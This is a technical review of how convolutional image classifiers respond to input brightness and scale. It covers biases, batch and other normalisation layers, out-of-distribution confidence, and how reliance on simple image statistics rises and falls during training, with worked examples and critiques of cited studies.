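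Biases in hidden layers allow more complicated behaviour. For example, the logit max(0, a − 1) − 2max(0, a − 2) is zero up to a = 1, rises to a peak at a = 2 and then falls. A class with this logit beats a class with a constant logit of 0.5 only when a is between 1.5 and 2.5. A network could use units like these to pick out a band of intensities, as in the interleaved-band task described earlier.

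Even a network with no biases at all usually has something equivalent, because it receives standardised pixels. With dataset mean μ and standard deviation σ, a weighted sum of them is

Σ wₖ(xₖ − μ)/σ = (1/σ) Σ wₖxₖ − (μ/σ) Σ wₖ

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so when someone rescales the raw pixels it acts exactly like a bias.

The toy image from the first section, with raw pixels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, shows the effect. Suppose class A's logit is the fourth standardised pixel and class B's is minus the second. The logits are then 1.2 and 0.4, so the classifier predicts A. Halving the raw pixels changes the logits to −0.4 and 1.2, so it predicts B, even though it has no biases. In terms of raw pixels, the logits are 4x₄ − 2 and 2 − 4x₂, and the prediction changes once the pixel values have been scaled down by about 17%.

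The extra term vanishes if a filter's weights add up to zero. The weights of many edge-detecting filters nearly do, since these filters measure differences between neighbouring pixels. If all the first filters in a homogeneous network have this property, dimming a photograph is a pure rescaling again, apart from effects at the image's borders. Shrinking every pixel towards μ instead of zero is also a pure rescaling, because it multiplies the standardised pixels by a constant.

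### What the gradient shows

There is a simple way to check how close a network is to being homogeneous on a particular image. For a homogeneous network, the logit of class c satisfies f_c(ax) = a f_c(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to a and setting a = 1 gives

Σ xₖ ∂f_c/∂xₖ = f_c(x)

This is Euler's identity. It means that the logit equals the sum of each pixel times the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel. For example, f = 3max(0, x₁ − x₂) is 6 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −3 for the second, and 3 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 6.

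With biases, the products no longer add up to the logit. Changing the function to 3max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) lowers its value to 3, but the products still add up to 6. The difference of −3 is the bias, −1, multiplied by the gradient with respect to the bias, 3. In any ReLU network, the pixel terms and bias terms add up to the logit, so the difference between the logit and the pixel sum is the total of the bias terms.

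Grabska-Barwińska shows how large this gap can be in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. For a photograph of a gazelle, the network's gazelle logit was 18.3. One can compute the corresponding sum at any layer by using that layer's activations instead of the pixels. These sums were very different from the logit, and many were negative. In a version retrained without biases, the sum at every layer was 20.2, the same as that version's logit.

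With or without biases, the pixel sum equals the rate at which the logit changes with the image's scale a, measured at a = 1. If the sum is larger for the runner-up than for the predicted class, a small increase in scale narrows the gap between their logits. This holds only for small changes, because larger ones can switch hidden units on or off.

### Removing the biases from real classifiers

To test how much biases matter in practice, Grabska-Barwińska took more than 20 ImageNet classifiers from a software package called Lucid and set all their biases to zero. Most of the modern ones stopped working. The six that still worked were AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of InceptionV1, one of which is also known as GoogleNet. All but one lost less than 1% accuracy on 50,000 test images. The exception was CaffeNet according to the main text, but the Caffe version of InceptionV1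 according to a caption in the supplement.

The six survivors are also the only networks in the survey without batch normalisation. This is a type of layer that standardises each channel during training and then uses a stored mean μ and variance v once training is over. With learned numbers γ and β, and a tiny constant ε to avoid division by zero, its output for an activation x is

γ(x − μ)/√(v + ε) + β = [γ/√(v + ε)] x + [β − γμ/√(v + ε)]

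The second bracket acts as a bias. Setting it to zero removes the centring that every later layer relied on during training, so it's not surprising that these networks fail. A network trained without biases might do just as well as the originals, so the failure doesn't show that biases are needed to recognise objects.

Grabska-Barwińska tested this by shrinking the biases of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 while retraining the networks to reproduce their original outputs. In ResNet-50, the biases included β and the stored means, while γ and the stored variances stayed fixed. The biases shrank over 200 stages of 200 training steps each, and training then continued with all biases at zero. VGG-16 recovered all of its accuracy, and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99%.

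The retrained ResNet-50 is the best evidence so far that recognition doesn't require the input norm. With no biases and fixed variances, each of its batch normalisation layers only multiplies by a constant, so the whole network is homogeneous. It can't give different classes to two inputs that differ only by a positive scale factor, yet it recognises ImageNet photographs about as well as the original. It could still use relative brightness, such as a bright sky above dark ground. The original ResNet-50 may also still use the norm, even though similar accuracy is possible without it.

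Without biases, the six surviving networks produced logits very close to their original logits multiplied by a constant less than 1. Removing the biases therefore made the networks less confident but seldom changed their predictions, much as dimming the input to a homogeneous network would.

The supplement also tests rescaling by multiplying the pixel values by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Only VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogleNet stayed accurate up to 100 times the original values, though the other version of InceptionV1 did almost as well. A second test shifted all pixel values by as much as the full range from black to white. The VGG and InceptionV1 networks without batch normalisation again did best overall.

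For VGG, surviving the loss of its biases and surviving extreme brightness are nearly the same result. Write f(x; b) for the logits of a ReLU network with biases b. Taking the factor a out of each layer in turn, as in the proof above, gives

f(ax; b) = a f(x; b/a)

Making the input 100 times larger has the same effect on the predicted class as dividing every bias by 100. So a network that works without biases should also tolerate very large inputs, as VGG does. Dimming the input by a factor of 100 is instead equivalent to making every bias 100 times larger. Many networks with batch normalisation handled dimming well, and Grabska-Barwińska suggests this may be because their training included artificially altered pictures.

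AlexNet and CaffeNet survived without biases but were less robust to rescaling. They use local response normalisation, which divides each activation by a power of a quantity that depends on the squared activations nearby:

x / (b + aS)^β

Here S is the squared term, and a, b and β are fixed settings unrelated to the symbols above. When activations are very large, b has little effect and the denominator grows like |x| to the power 2β. In GoogleNet β is 0.5, so the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate and the output levels off. In AlexNet and CaffeNet β is 0.75, so the output shrinks as the input grows. If very large activations become 100 times larger, the output becomes ten times smaller. Grabska-Barwińska suspects that this difference explains GoogleNet's robustness. The paper's explanation gives β as 2, but its list of settings gives β = 0.5 and b = 2, and the explanation is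 correct only if β is 0.5.

### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation is one of several layers that subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. These layers compute the two numbers from different sets of activations. *LocalNorm* (Yin, Schaafsma and colleagues, 2019) compares the main types.

| Type | Activations that share a mean and standard deviation | Source of these numbers at test time | Effect of multiplying the layer's input by a |
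|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | One channel, across all positions and all images in a batch | Stored from training | The output changes |
| Layer | All channels and positions of one image | The image itself | None |
| Group | A subset of channels, all positions of one image | The image itself | None |
| Instance | One channel, all positions of one image | The image itself | None |

The last column follows from a short calculation. If all the activations that share a mean and standard deviation become a times larger, then so do both of these numbers, and

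(ax − aμ)/(aσ) = (x − μ)/σ

Batch normalisation uses fixed values of μ and σ after training, so the magnitude of a single image doesn't cancel out and passes through with a bias added. Since batch normalisation is common in convolutional classifiers, one can't assume that "normalised" networks are insensitive to magnitude.

The other types of normalisation remove different amounts of information. Layer normalisation removes one mean and one scale per image, so a channel that responds more strongly than another still does afterwards. Instance normalisation removes each channel's mean and scale separately, so differences in strength between channels are lost. The swapping experiments of Nuriel and colleagues suggested that some of these differences reflect content in late layers.

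Normalisation removes the magnitude of the photograph completely only if the layers before it are homogeneous. If the pipeline has already subtracted a dataset mean, or if an earlier layer has biases, dimming the photograph changes the pattern of the activations as well as their scale, and normalising can't undo the change in pattern. Many networks also have connections that bypass the normalisation. If a block computes x + F(norm(x)), where F stands for the block's own layers, multiplying x by a gives ax + F(norm(x)). Only the first term scales with a, so a larger input makes the block's own contribution relatively smaller.

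Yin and colleagues designed LocalNorm, a version of batch normalisation meant to adapt to new lighting and noise. It splits each training batch into groups of images and gives each group its own γ and β, so that the network learns to handle varying statistics. At test time it computes the mean and standard deviation from the test images. If it processes one image at a time, it computes both for each channel from that image alone, which makes it equivalent to instance normalisation.

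| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Stanford Cars, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 88.83% | 91.74% | 88.17% |
| LocalNorm, one test image at a time | 65.88% | 32.33% | 88.39% |
| LocalNorm, a batch of test images | 92.07% | 91.15% | 89.34% |

On Stanford Cars, a collection of larger photographs of 196 kinds of car, removing each image's own channel statistics did not reduce accuracy, so recognising cars doesn't seem to need them. On the small CIFAR-10 images, accuracy collapsed. Yin and colleagues attribute this to image size, because a 32 by 32 image contains too few activations to give reliable statistics. The network had also trained with statistics from 16 images at a time, so using those of a single image was a change from training. The collapse therefore may not mean that classifiers need magnitude for small images.

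On MNIST digits with a noise level of 1, LocalNorm classified 97.8% correctly, compared with 44.7% for batch normalisation. At a noise level of 2, LocalNorm classified 75.0% correctly, while batch normalisation did no better than chance. Yin and colleagues call the noise additive, but their formula multiplies each pixel by 1 + ξ, where ξ is random with mean zero. Before any clipping, this doubles the average squared norm of the raw image at level 1 and makes it five times larger at level 2. LocalNorm computed its statistics from a batch of equally noisy digits, so it could divide out the increase they shared. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting magnitude, but the noise also breaks up the strokes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

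### Images with no contrast

Dividing by an image's own contrast raises the question of what happens when there isn't any. *ConwayNet* has an unusually clear example. Its first layer contains fixed functions called gates, which depend on the average m of the eight pixels around each position. Before applying the gates, the layer replaces m with

|m − median| / max|m − median|

where the median and maximum are over all positions in the image. Doubling the contrast around the median doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the gates stay the same.

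At a contrast of 0.00001, far too low for people to see, the network still classified 80% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 94% at a contrast of 0.1. For coloured digits the figures were 92% and 99%. The drop in accuracy may come from an ordinary convolution in the same layer, which receives the image without this normalisation.

The denominator has a lower limit of 0.000001 to avoid dividing by zero. Below this limit, the gates switch off and every unit in the first layer takes the same value. The later layers then receive no information about the image but still produce logits. This explains why, as mentioned earlier, every uniform grey image went to one class with probability 1.00. Removing magnitude from the input therefore doesn't guarantee low-confidence predictions when there is nothing to recognise. The test used one training run for each of two networks, so other runs might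 favour a different class or be less confident.

A proof by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) appears to explain such behaviour for normalised networks in general. In *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, they study classifiers trained on many more examples of some classes than of others. They use the network's output for a uniform image to measure its bias towards the common classes. They claim that after a normalisation layer, the logits of any uniform image equal the layer's biases, whatever the image's grey level k.

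The claim needs more conditions than it states. The proof considers a two-layer network with no biases in the first layer, and its last step sets k to 0, so it proves the claim only for a black image. The result holds if the normalisation layer computes each channel's mean from the uniform image. Each channel then has the same value everywhere, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and only the bias remains. Instance normalisation computes the mean this way, but convolutions usually add a border of zeros, which makes the response uneven near the edges.

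Ordinary batch normalisation at test time doesn't meet this condition, because it uses the stored mean. Suppose a channel's response to a uniform image is k, and the stored mean and standard deviation are 0.5 and 0.25. The normalised response is −1.2 for k = 0.2 and 1.2 for k = 0.8, so it still depends on the grey level. An appendix to the paper also reports a different output when the network uses stored statistics. Layer and group normalisation don't meet the condition either. If two channels in a group respond with k and 2k, normalisation turns these into −1 and 1 for every positive k. This removes the grey level, but the results aren't zero, so the logits need not equal the biases.

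Cheng and colleagues' experimental results don't depend on the proof. In a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, the network's output for the uniform image closely followed the class frequencies, and this pattern disappeared when they removed the bias terms. So when an image has little content, the biases can act as a guess based on how common each class was in training.

### Very bright and very dark inputs

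The effect of biases is easiest to see at extreme scales. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it behaves like a linear function as long as no unit switches on or off. Along a ray, the number of switches is finite. Beyond the last one, the logit of each class has the form

a u_c + v_c

where u_c and v_c no longer change with a. The class with the largest u_c eventually wins, and its probability approaches 100% as a grows, unless two classes tie for the largest value. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a general result of this kind in 2019, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*. The result also covers networks with test-time batch normalisation, which is linear apart from a constant. It doesn't cover networks that normalise each image's activations just before the final linear layer, because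 their logits can't grow without limit.

In the identity f(ax; b) = a f(x; b/a), b/a approaches zero as a grows, so apart from ties the network eventually predicts the class it would predict without biases. For VGG this is usually the right class, since VGG lost hardly any accuracy when Grabska-Barwińska removed its biases. Most networks with batch normalisation fail without their biases, so at extreme brightness they should mostly predict the wrong class, with almost complete confidence.

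Photographs can't get that bright, however, because pixel values have an upper limit. The toy image, whose brightest pixel is 0.8, can be scaled by only 1.25 before that pixel reaches 1. Beyond this point a camera or image editor clips the pixel, which changes the vector's direction. Hein and colleagues' theorem therefore applies mainly to inputs that no camera produces.

Dimming has no such limit until the image is completely black. If the network receives raw pixels, a black image is the zero vector, and only the biases contribute to the logits. With standardised pixels the vector isn't zero, as the first section's table showed, but all black images of the same size still produce identical logits. As photographs get darker, the network's predictions therefore converge on a single class.

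In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a similar convergence in 2023 without dimming the images. As inputs became less like the training data, for example through stronger corruption, predictions often moved towards the best constant guess, which is the prediction that gives the lowest average loss when used for every input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, this guess matches the class frequencies in the training data. They attribute the shift to unfamiliar inputs tending to produce smaller activations in the later layers, which leaves the biases with more influence.

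This is consistent with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, in which confidence grows without limit far from the training data. The theorem is about scaling up an input without changing its direction, whereas corruption mostly changes the direction. An input with a large norm can still produce small activations later in the network if its pattern doesn't match the network's filters, so the feature norm can fall while the input norm rises.

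## How reliance on simple image statistics changes during training

No known study tests whether a network depends on the input norm more at the end of training than early on. Several studies track related quantities during training, such as the average image of each class or the response to a large patch of sky. In most of them, the network's reliance on these simple image statistics rises early and falls later.

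### An early phase of constant answers

Trained classifiers often revert to the best constant guess on unfamiliar images. When training minimises squared error, this guess is the average label. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks learn this constant guess before they learn to tell inputs apart (*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*).

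The study's main task has eight items, each with labels at three levels of a hierarchy. The image version uses eight classes of MNIST digits as the items. Convolutional networks at first changed their outputs by nearly the same amount for every digit. Their average output approached the constant answer, then moved away from it as the networks learned the digits. People who learned a version of the task over three days showed a similar pattern of errors early on.

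The cause is easiest to see in linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers. Such a network learns a set of patterns, each linking a direction in the inputs to a direction in the labels. If a two-layer network starts with small weights, the strength of a pattern at time t is

a(t) = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(d a₀)) e^(−2st/τ))

Here s measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to labels across the dataset, d measures how strong the inputs are in the pattern's direction, a₀ is the starting strength, and τ depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped and reaches half its final height at t = τ ln(s/(d a₀) − 1)/(2s), so the network learns patterns with a large s earlier. A bias works like an extra input that equals 1 for every image, so it strengthens the pattern that all the images share, whose output is the average label.

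Magnitude has a small role in this phase. Up to a constant, the shared pattern contributes

a(t) (1 + x̄·x) ȳ

to the output for an image x, where x̄ is the average image, ȳ is the average label and the 1 comes from the bias. With raw pixels, brighter images usually have a larger x̄·x and so get larger outputs. But the contribution is always a multiple of ȳ, so brightness affects its size and not which class it favours. Rubruck and colleagues also observed the constant phase in networks without biases when the inputs were correlated with each other. In that case the 1 disappears and the contribution is proportional to the image's scale.

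### Grafting the statistics of one class onto another

Belrose and colleagues studied what networks use once they start to distinguish between images. They ranked the statistics of a class by order. First-order statistics are the average values of each pixel across the class, and second-order statistics are the variances of pixels and the covariances of pairs of pixels. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at a time.

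Their reason to expect low orders first comes from a Taylor expansion of the loss L around the average input μ. For an image with a single pixel x, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²]/2 + L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³]/6 + …

The order-n term of the network's Taylor expansion has n! in its denominator, so the low-order terms should dominate at the start of training. As the network adapts to the data, its higher derivatives can grow, and the higher-order terms start to matter. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because it assumes that the derivatives are reasonably well behaved at the start. The ReLU also has no such expansion, although smooth functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

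If a network uses only low-order statistics, it should pass two tests:

- **Grafting.** Editing images of class A so that their low-order statistics match those of class B should make the network classify them as B.
- **Deletion.** Replacing real images with random ones that share only the low-order statistics of their class should not reduce accuracy.

For grafting, Belrose and colleagues edited images in several ways. Quantile normalisation treats each pixel position and colour channel separately. If a pixel in a dog picture is brighter than the same pixel in 80% of dog pictures, the edit gives it the value that is brighter than 80% of goldfish pictures at that position. In their example, an edited Pekinese is still obviously a dog, but its fur is reddish and the grass around it is slightly darker. Another method, bounded shift, changes only the class average, moving pixel values as little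 as possible while keeping them between 0 and 1.

Gaussian optimal transport also changes the covariances. If the source class has mean image m_P and covariance matrix Σ_P, and the target class has m_Q and Σ_Q, an image x becomes

T(x) = A(x − m_P) + m_Q

A = Σ_P^(−1/2) (Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_P^(−1/2)

With a single pixel, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If the source class has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, and the target has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, a pixel of 0.4 becomes 2 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8. This resembles the swap in permuted AdaIN, but uses the statistics of whole classes of images instead of one image's channels. The matrix version also adjusts how pixels vary together. Among all linear edits of this kind that produce the target's mean and covariance, it moves the images by the smallest average squared distance.

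Belrose and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ConvNeXt V2, and a transformer, Swin V2, in five sizes each. Training lasted 65,536 steps with 128 images per step, or about 168 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They tested saved copies of the networks on edited images and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the target class.

Early in training, all the networks scored well above the 10% expected from random guessing. After quantile normalisation, they tended to choose the target class between about 16 and 4,096 steps, most often at around 512. With Gaussian optimal transport, ConvNeXt peaked at over 40% after 1,024 steps, less than three passes through the data. The effect then faded, and accuracy often ended below 10%. Accuracy below chance means that the networks were recognising the original object, not just ignoring the grafted statistics. A network that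 confidently recognises the object predicts its source class, which always counts as wrong here, so its accuracy approaches zero.

The deletion test gave a similar result. To keep only first-order information, Belrose and colleagues drew each pixel independently from its distribution in the class. For second-order information, they drew images from a Gaussian distribution with the class's mean and covariance, or used an optimisation method that also kept pixel values in the valid range. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on the first-order images than on the second-order ones, and declined after the peak on both. On some datasets, some networks early in training classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real photographs.

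Model size hardly affected the curves. The learning rate was still warming up during the first 2,000 steps, so the exact timing may depend on that warm-up. But the general pattern also appeared in RegNet-Y, another convolutional architecture, which Belrose and colleagues trained with a different optimiser and no such warm-up.

Results varied more across datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the later decline was small, probably because means and covariances are enough to generate realistic-looking digits and clothes. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, no network beat chance on first-order synthetic images. Belrose and colleagues suspect that the variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds makes the average image of a digit nearly useless.

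### What grafting does to the norm

For a class with mean image m and covariance matrix Σ, the average squared norm is

E‖x‖² = ‖m‖² + trace(Σ)

where the trace is the sum of the pixel variances. Gaussian optimal transport gives the edited images the target's m and Σ, and therefore its average squared norm. The same holds for standardised pixels.

A network that classified images mainly by norm should thus still assign many grafted images to the target class at the end of training, provided the norms of the two classes differ enough to separate them. Instead, the networks assigned fewer grafted images to the target class as training progressed. For CIFAR-10, this is evidence against growing reliance on means and covariances, and it makes the training version of the magnitude hypothesis less likely.

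This is weaker evidence about the norm itself, because the edit matches the average squared norm, but individual images can still have norms typical of the source class. Where two classes already have similar average norms, the edit hardly changes them, so the network's prediction reveals little about the norm's effect. The network could also still depend slightly on the norm without this affecting many predictions.

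The early results can't show that networks begin by using the norm, either, because the edit also changes other statistics. For a 32 by 32 colour image, it changes 3,072 means and about 4.7 million variances and covariances. A network could recognise the target class by its bluish upper half without responding to the norm. A cleaner test would change only the norm and repeat the measurement on the same saved copies.

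### Networks that stop at class averages

Training on very noisy images can show how a classifier based on first-order statistics behaves, because the noise destroys almost all other information. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They replaced each training pixel with a random value with probability p, left the labels unchanged, and tested the networks on clean images. Even with 80% of the training pixels replaced, accuracy was about 70% or higher on all three datasets.

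Single images are nearly unreadable at this noise level, but averaging many of them cancels the noise. If 90% of the pixels are random values between 0 and 1, the average noisy image of a class is 0.1 times its clean average plus a constant 0.45. The class average therefore remains a faint but consistent signal, while details that vary from image to image are much harder to recover.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues showed mathematically that a very wide network trained on such data should choose the class i with the largest score

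(1/d) Σₖ xₖ (cᵢₖ − cₖ)

where d is the number of pixels, cᵢ is the average image of class i and c is the average of all the training images. They call this a centroid classifier, since a centroid is an average point. The rule is the same for any number of layers and a wide range of activation functions. With 97% of the pixels replaced, the formula matched the average outputs of real networks almost exactly, after fitting two constants. These networks had 2,048 units per layer and trained on only 4,000 images, in a setting chosen to fit the theory. Below about 90% corruption, accuracy began to depart from the prediction, so the formula doesn't describe networks trained on ordinary images.

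The main derivation normalizes every clean image to mean 0 and the same norm, so it can't show whether the norm helps. However, the score has no constant term, so rescaling the test image by a positive factor can't change the predicted class. Shuffling the image's pixels would preserve its norm but disrupt its match with the class averages. A classifier can therefore depend entirely on the simplest class statistics without detecting the norm.

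Brightness can still matter when the same rule is applied to raw pixels. Adding a constant b to every pixel adds b times the average of cᵢₖ − cₖ to the score of class i, which favours classes brighter than average. On MNIST, this would move predictions towards digits with a lot of ink. In the normalised version, every class average has mean 0, so this effect disappears.

The rule also differs slightly from choosing the closest class average. The squared distance from x to cᵢ is ‖x‖² − 2x·cᵢ + ‖cᵢ‖², and the score leaves out the last term. Compared with true distance, it therefore favours classes whose average image has a large norm. After normalisation, these are the classes whose images are most alike, because averaging dissimilar images cancels much of their contrast.

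### Why large features come first

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, offer an explanation for why networks pick up simple cues early and partly drop them later. They trained an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and tracked its loss on every training image. The images whose loss changed most in a single step tended to fall into pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but had different labels, such as a group of planes and a group of other objects, both in front of a blue sky. Rosenfeld and Risteski call such features opposing signals, because using the feature lowers the loss on one group and raises it on the other.

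"Large" here refers to the activations that a feature produces inside the network, not to the norm of the image. A network starts using a large feature such as sky in roughly this way:

1. The random starting weights don't provide the subtle features needed to tell a plane from a bird. A big area of blue, however, already produces large activations.
2. The gradient for a weight is the error at the weight's output times the activation coming in. Weights that receive large activations therefore change most.
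3. The changed weight multiplies the same large activation again, so the effect on the output grows with the square of the activation. For the same error and learning rate, an activation of 10 changes the output 400 times as much as an activation of 0.5.
4. The network soon gives each sky image the class probabilities found among sky images in general. Without better features, this is the best it can do.

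Planes and non-planes then pull on the sky weights about equally hard in opposite directions, and the network settles into a balance. With infinitely small steps it would stay there. Real training takes steps of finite size, which can overshoot. Let w be the distance of a sky weight from its balanced value, and h the curvature of the loss in that direction. The loss near the balance is about hw²/2, so a step with learning rate η turns w into

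(1 − ηh)w

The magnitude of w shrinks if the learning rate η times the curvature h is below 2, but if ηh is above 2, w changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows. At a learning rate of 0.1, w grows when the curvature is above 20.

Training tends to raise the curvature until it reaches this limit. In Rosenfeld and Risteski's simplified linear model, the curvature for the weights on the opposing signal is αc², where α measures the signal's strength and c is an output weight shared with the useful features. As training increases c to use those features better, the curvature rises too, even though the network has almost stopped using the opposing signal. They prove that this increase occurs and use simulations to show the oscillation that follows.

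Once ηh exceeds 2, one step makes the network predict "plane" for most sky images and the next step reverses this. The oscillation also weakens the feature, as a small example shows. Let s be the strength of the sky feature and ws the score for "plane", with equal numbers of planes and other objects in front of a sky. If p is the resulting probability of "plane", the derivative of the average loss with respect to s is

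w(p − ½)

At the balance, w is 0 and p is ½, so the derivative of the loss with respect to s is zero. On either side, w and p − ½ have the same sign, so the derivative is positive and gradient descent reduces s. For example, when p is 0.9, the error is 0.1 on planes and 0.9 on other objects. The images misclassified because of the sky have the larger gradient, so training reduces the network's reliance on the sky.

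### A sky-coloured image

To check this account, Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the ResNet-18 an image that was a single block of sky colour and recorded the network's output throughout training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the entire training set. The feature norm of the block rose rapidly at first. The predicted class then began to swing towards and away from "plane" (and to a lesser extent "ship"), while the feature norm slowly declined. The decline was uneven, and the sky feature briefly came back at around step 3,000.

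Rosenfeld and Risteski found similar patterns for red, green, white and black blocks and for a photograph consisting mostly of grass. The black and white blocks help separate feature norm from input norm. In raw pixels, black has a norm of zero and white has the largest possible norm, so a rise and fall for both colours can't come from a large raw norm. After standardisation, though, both colours are far from the average image, so a large standardised norm might contribute. They didn't vary the norm of the blocks separately from their colour.

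If overshooting causes the decline, much smaller steps should prevent it. Rosenfeld and Risteski tested this by training VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, at learning rates of 0.1 and about 0.0005 (some captions give 0.005). The two runs were very similar until training at the larger rate became unstable. From then on, the feature norms of the blocks slowly declined at the larger rate but kept growing at the smaller one. This is the best evidence that oscillation causes the decline. It is also a case where the response to a simple image does keep growing late in training, though this takes an unusually small learning rate.

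How much the feature norms fall also depends on the network and the optimiser. They fell much less in VGG-11 than in ResNet-18, even at the ordinary learning rate, which Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute to VGG's lack of connections that bypass layers. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, ResNet-18's feature norms fell quickly and the oscillation soon ended. Training on small random batches, as most people do, still produced opposing swings in the loss, but they were less regular.

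The falling feature norm is consistent with the grafting experiments, in which edited images misled the network less as training went on. It doesn't prove that sky has less influence on real photographs, because that influence also depends on the output weights and the other features present. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that as networks learn more complex functions, they also unlearn simple ones, which lets better features with smaller activations take over.

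### Weight norm and the abandonment of shortcuts

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* proposes another reason why networks might abandon shortcuts late in training. Its norm, as noted earlier, is that of the weights, not of the image. The idea is that a network relying on a shortcut needs larger weights than one that uses the real object. Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would then gradually move the network from the shortcut to the object. If V₁ and V₂ are the squared weight norms of the two solutions, η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the predicted delay is proportional to

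(1/(ηλ)) log(V₁/V₂)

The logarithm appears because each step shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction. In the main test, the border colour matched the label in 95% of the training pictures, which came from CIFAR-10.

| Weight decay | What happened to the squared weight norm | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | Grew, with almost no later decline | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | Rose, then fell by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
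| 0.5–1.0 | Fell by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The theory predicts that the network should keep depending on the border under weak decay and stop depending on it under intermediate decay, but accuracy was at least as high with weak decay as with intermediate decay. The predicted relationship between decay strength and delay also did not hold on these pictures, as the paper acknowledges. On Waterbirds, which has birds on land and water backgrounds, accuracy on the hardest group stayed between 7% and 9% regardless of decay strength.

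A comparison of two kinds of normalisation also weakens the link between shrinking weights and dropping a shortcut. The squared weight norm of a ResNet-18 fell by 67% with group normalisation and 66% with batch normalisation, but accuracy without borders was 50.5% with group normalisation and 78.1% with batch normalisation. The paper concludes that shrinking weights are necessary but not sufficient for dropping a shortcut, but the results for weak decay cast doubt on whether they are necessary.

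The argument also has a logical problem. The paper's definition requires the shortcut solution to have the larger weight norm, but a later remark assumes that it has the smaller one to explain why networks find the shortcut first. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves every predicted class unchanged. Whether such a network uses a shortcut must therefore depend on how its weights change relative to each other, which the total norm doesn't capture.

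Regardless of the theory, the experiments showed that accuracy on pictures without borders fell from 78.2% when the border matched the label in half of the training pictures to 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95% and about chance at 100%. Opposing signals would explain this well. As long as some borders are wrong, relying on the border raises the loss on those pictures, which discourages the shortcut. When every border matches, no training picture has this effect. In ordinary photographs, a class's norms usually overlap with those of other classes, so if a network starts to rely on the norm, its loss will rise on some training images.

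## What the late layers do with magnitude

Under the depth reading of the magnitude hypothesis, the last layers of a trained network respond more to magnitude than to content. The evidence from training doesn't settle whether they do. For this reading to be true, the feature norm just before the logits would have to depend on the norm of the image and influence the predicted class.

### Length and direction in the final logit

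Let h be the last activation vector, w_c the weights of class c and b_c its bias. The logit is a weighted sum plus the bias, and a weighted sum equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle θ_c between them:

f_c = ‖h‖ ‖w_c‖ cos θ_c + b_c

The cosine is 1 when h points the same way as w_c and 0 when the two are perpendicular. Only the feature norm ‖h‖ and the cosine depend on the image, and the feature norm is the same for every class.

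The feature norm can change the order of the classes only through the biases. Suppose two classes have weight vectors of length 1, and the feature vector h has a cosine of 0.8 with the first and 0.6 with the second. Without biases, a feature norm of 5 gives logits of 4 and 3, so the first class gets a probability of 73%. A feature norm of 20 gives logits of 16 and 12, which raises the probability to 98%, but the network predicts the first class at any norm. If the second class has a bias of 1, the network predicts the second class at a feature norm of 2, where the logits are 1.6 and 2.2, and the first class at a norm of 10, where they are 8 and 7.

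*Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting geometry. If two feature vectors both have "orange" as their top class, so does any sum of positive multiples of them, because each term favours "orange" over every other class. Each class therefore occupies a cone with its tip at the origin. The argument leaves out the biases, which move the boundaries of the cones.

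How far the boundaries move depends on the size of the biases. *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition* (Thorat, Doerig and Kietzmann, 2023) measured their size in a network that processes each image over ten steps and sorts it into one of 100 classes. The vector of output biases had a length of 0.27, while feature norms ranged from 5.1 to 17.9. The network's best accuracy was 53%, with or without the biases. Two entries of a vector that short can differ by at most 0.38, so these biases can reverse the order of two classes only if one would be less than 1.5 times as probable as the other without them.

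A small feature norm can still matter indirectly. In the two-class example without biases, the distance from h to the boundary is 0.14 times the feature norm, so a small change can move a short vector across it. Thorat and colleagues found that feature vectors in their network moved about equally far from one step to the next whether or not the current answer was correct. But vectors with a wrong answer were shorter and closer to the boundary, which made it easier for later steps to correct them.

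### Scaling and shifting hidden activations

Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, changed the scale of hidden activations directly. He trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, using either the ReLU or the absolute value as the nonlinear function. After training, he replaced each hidden unit's weighted sum x with

min(scale × x + offset, clip)

and measured accuracy again. He repeated each experiment 20 times.

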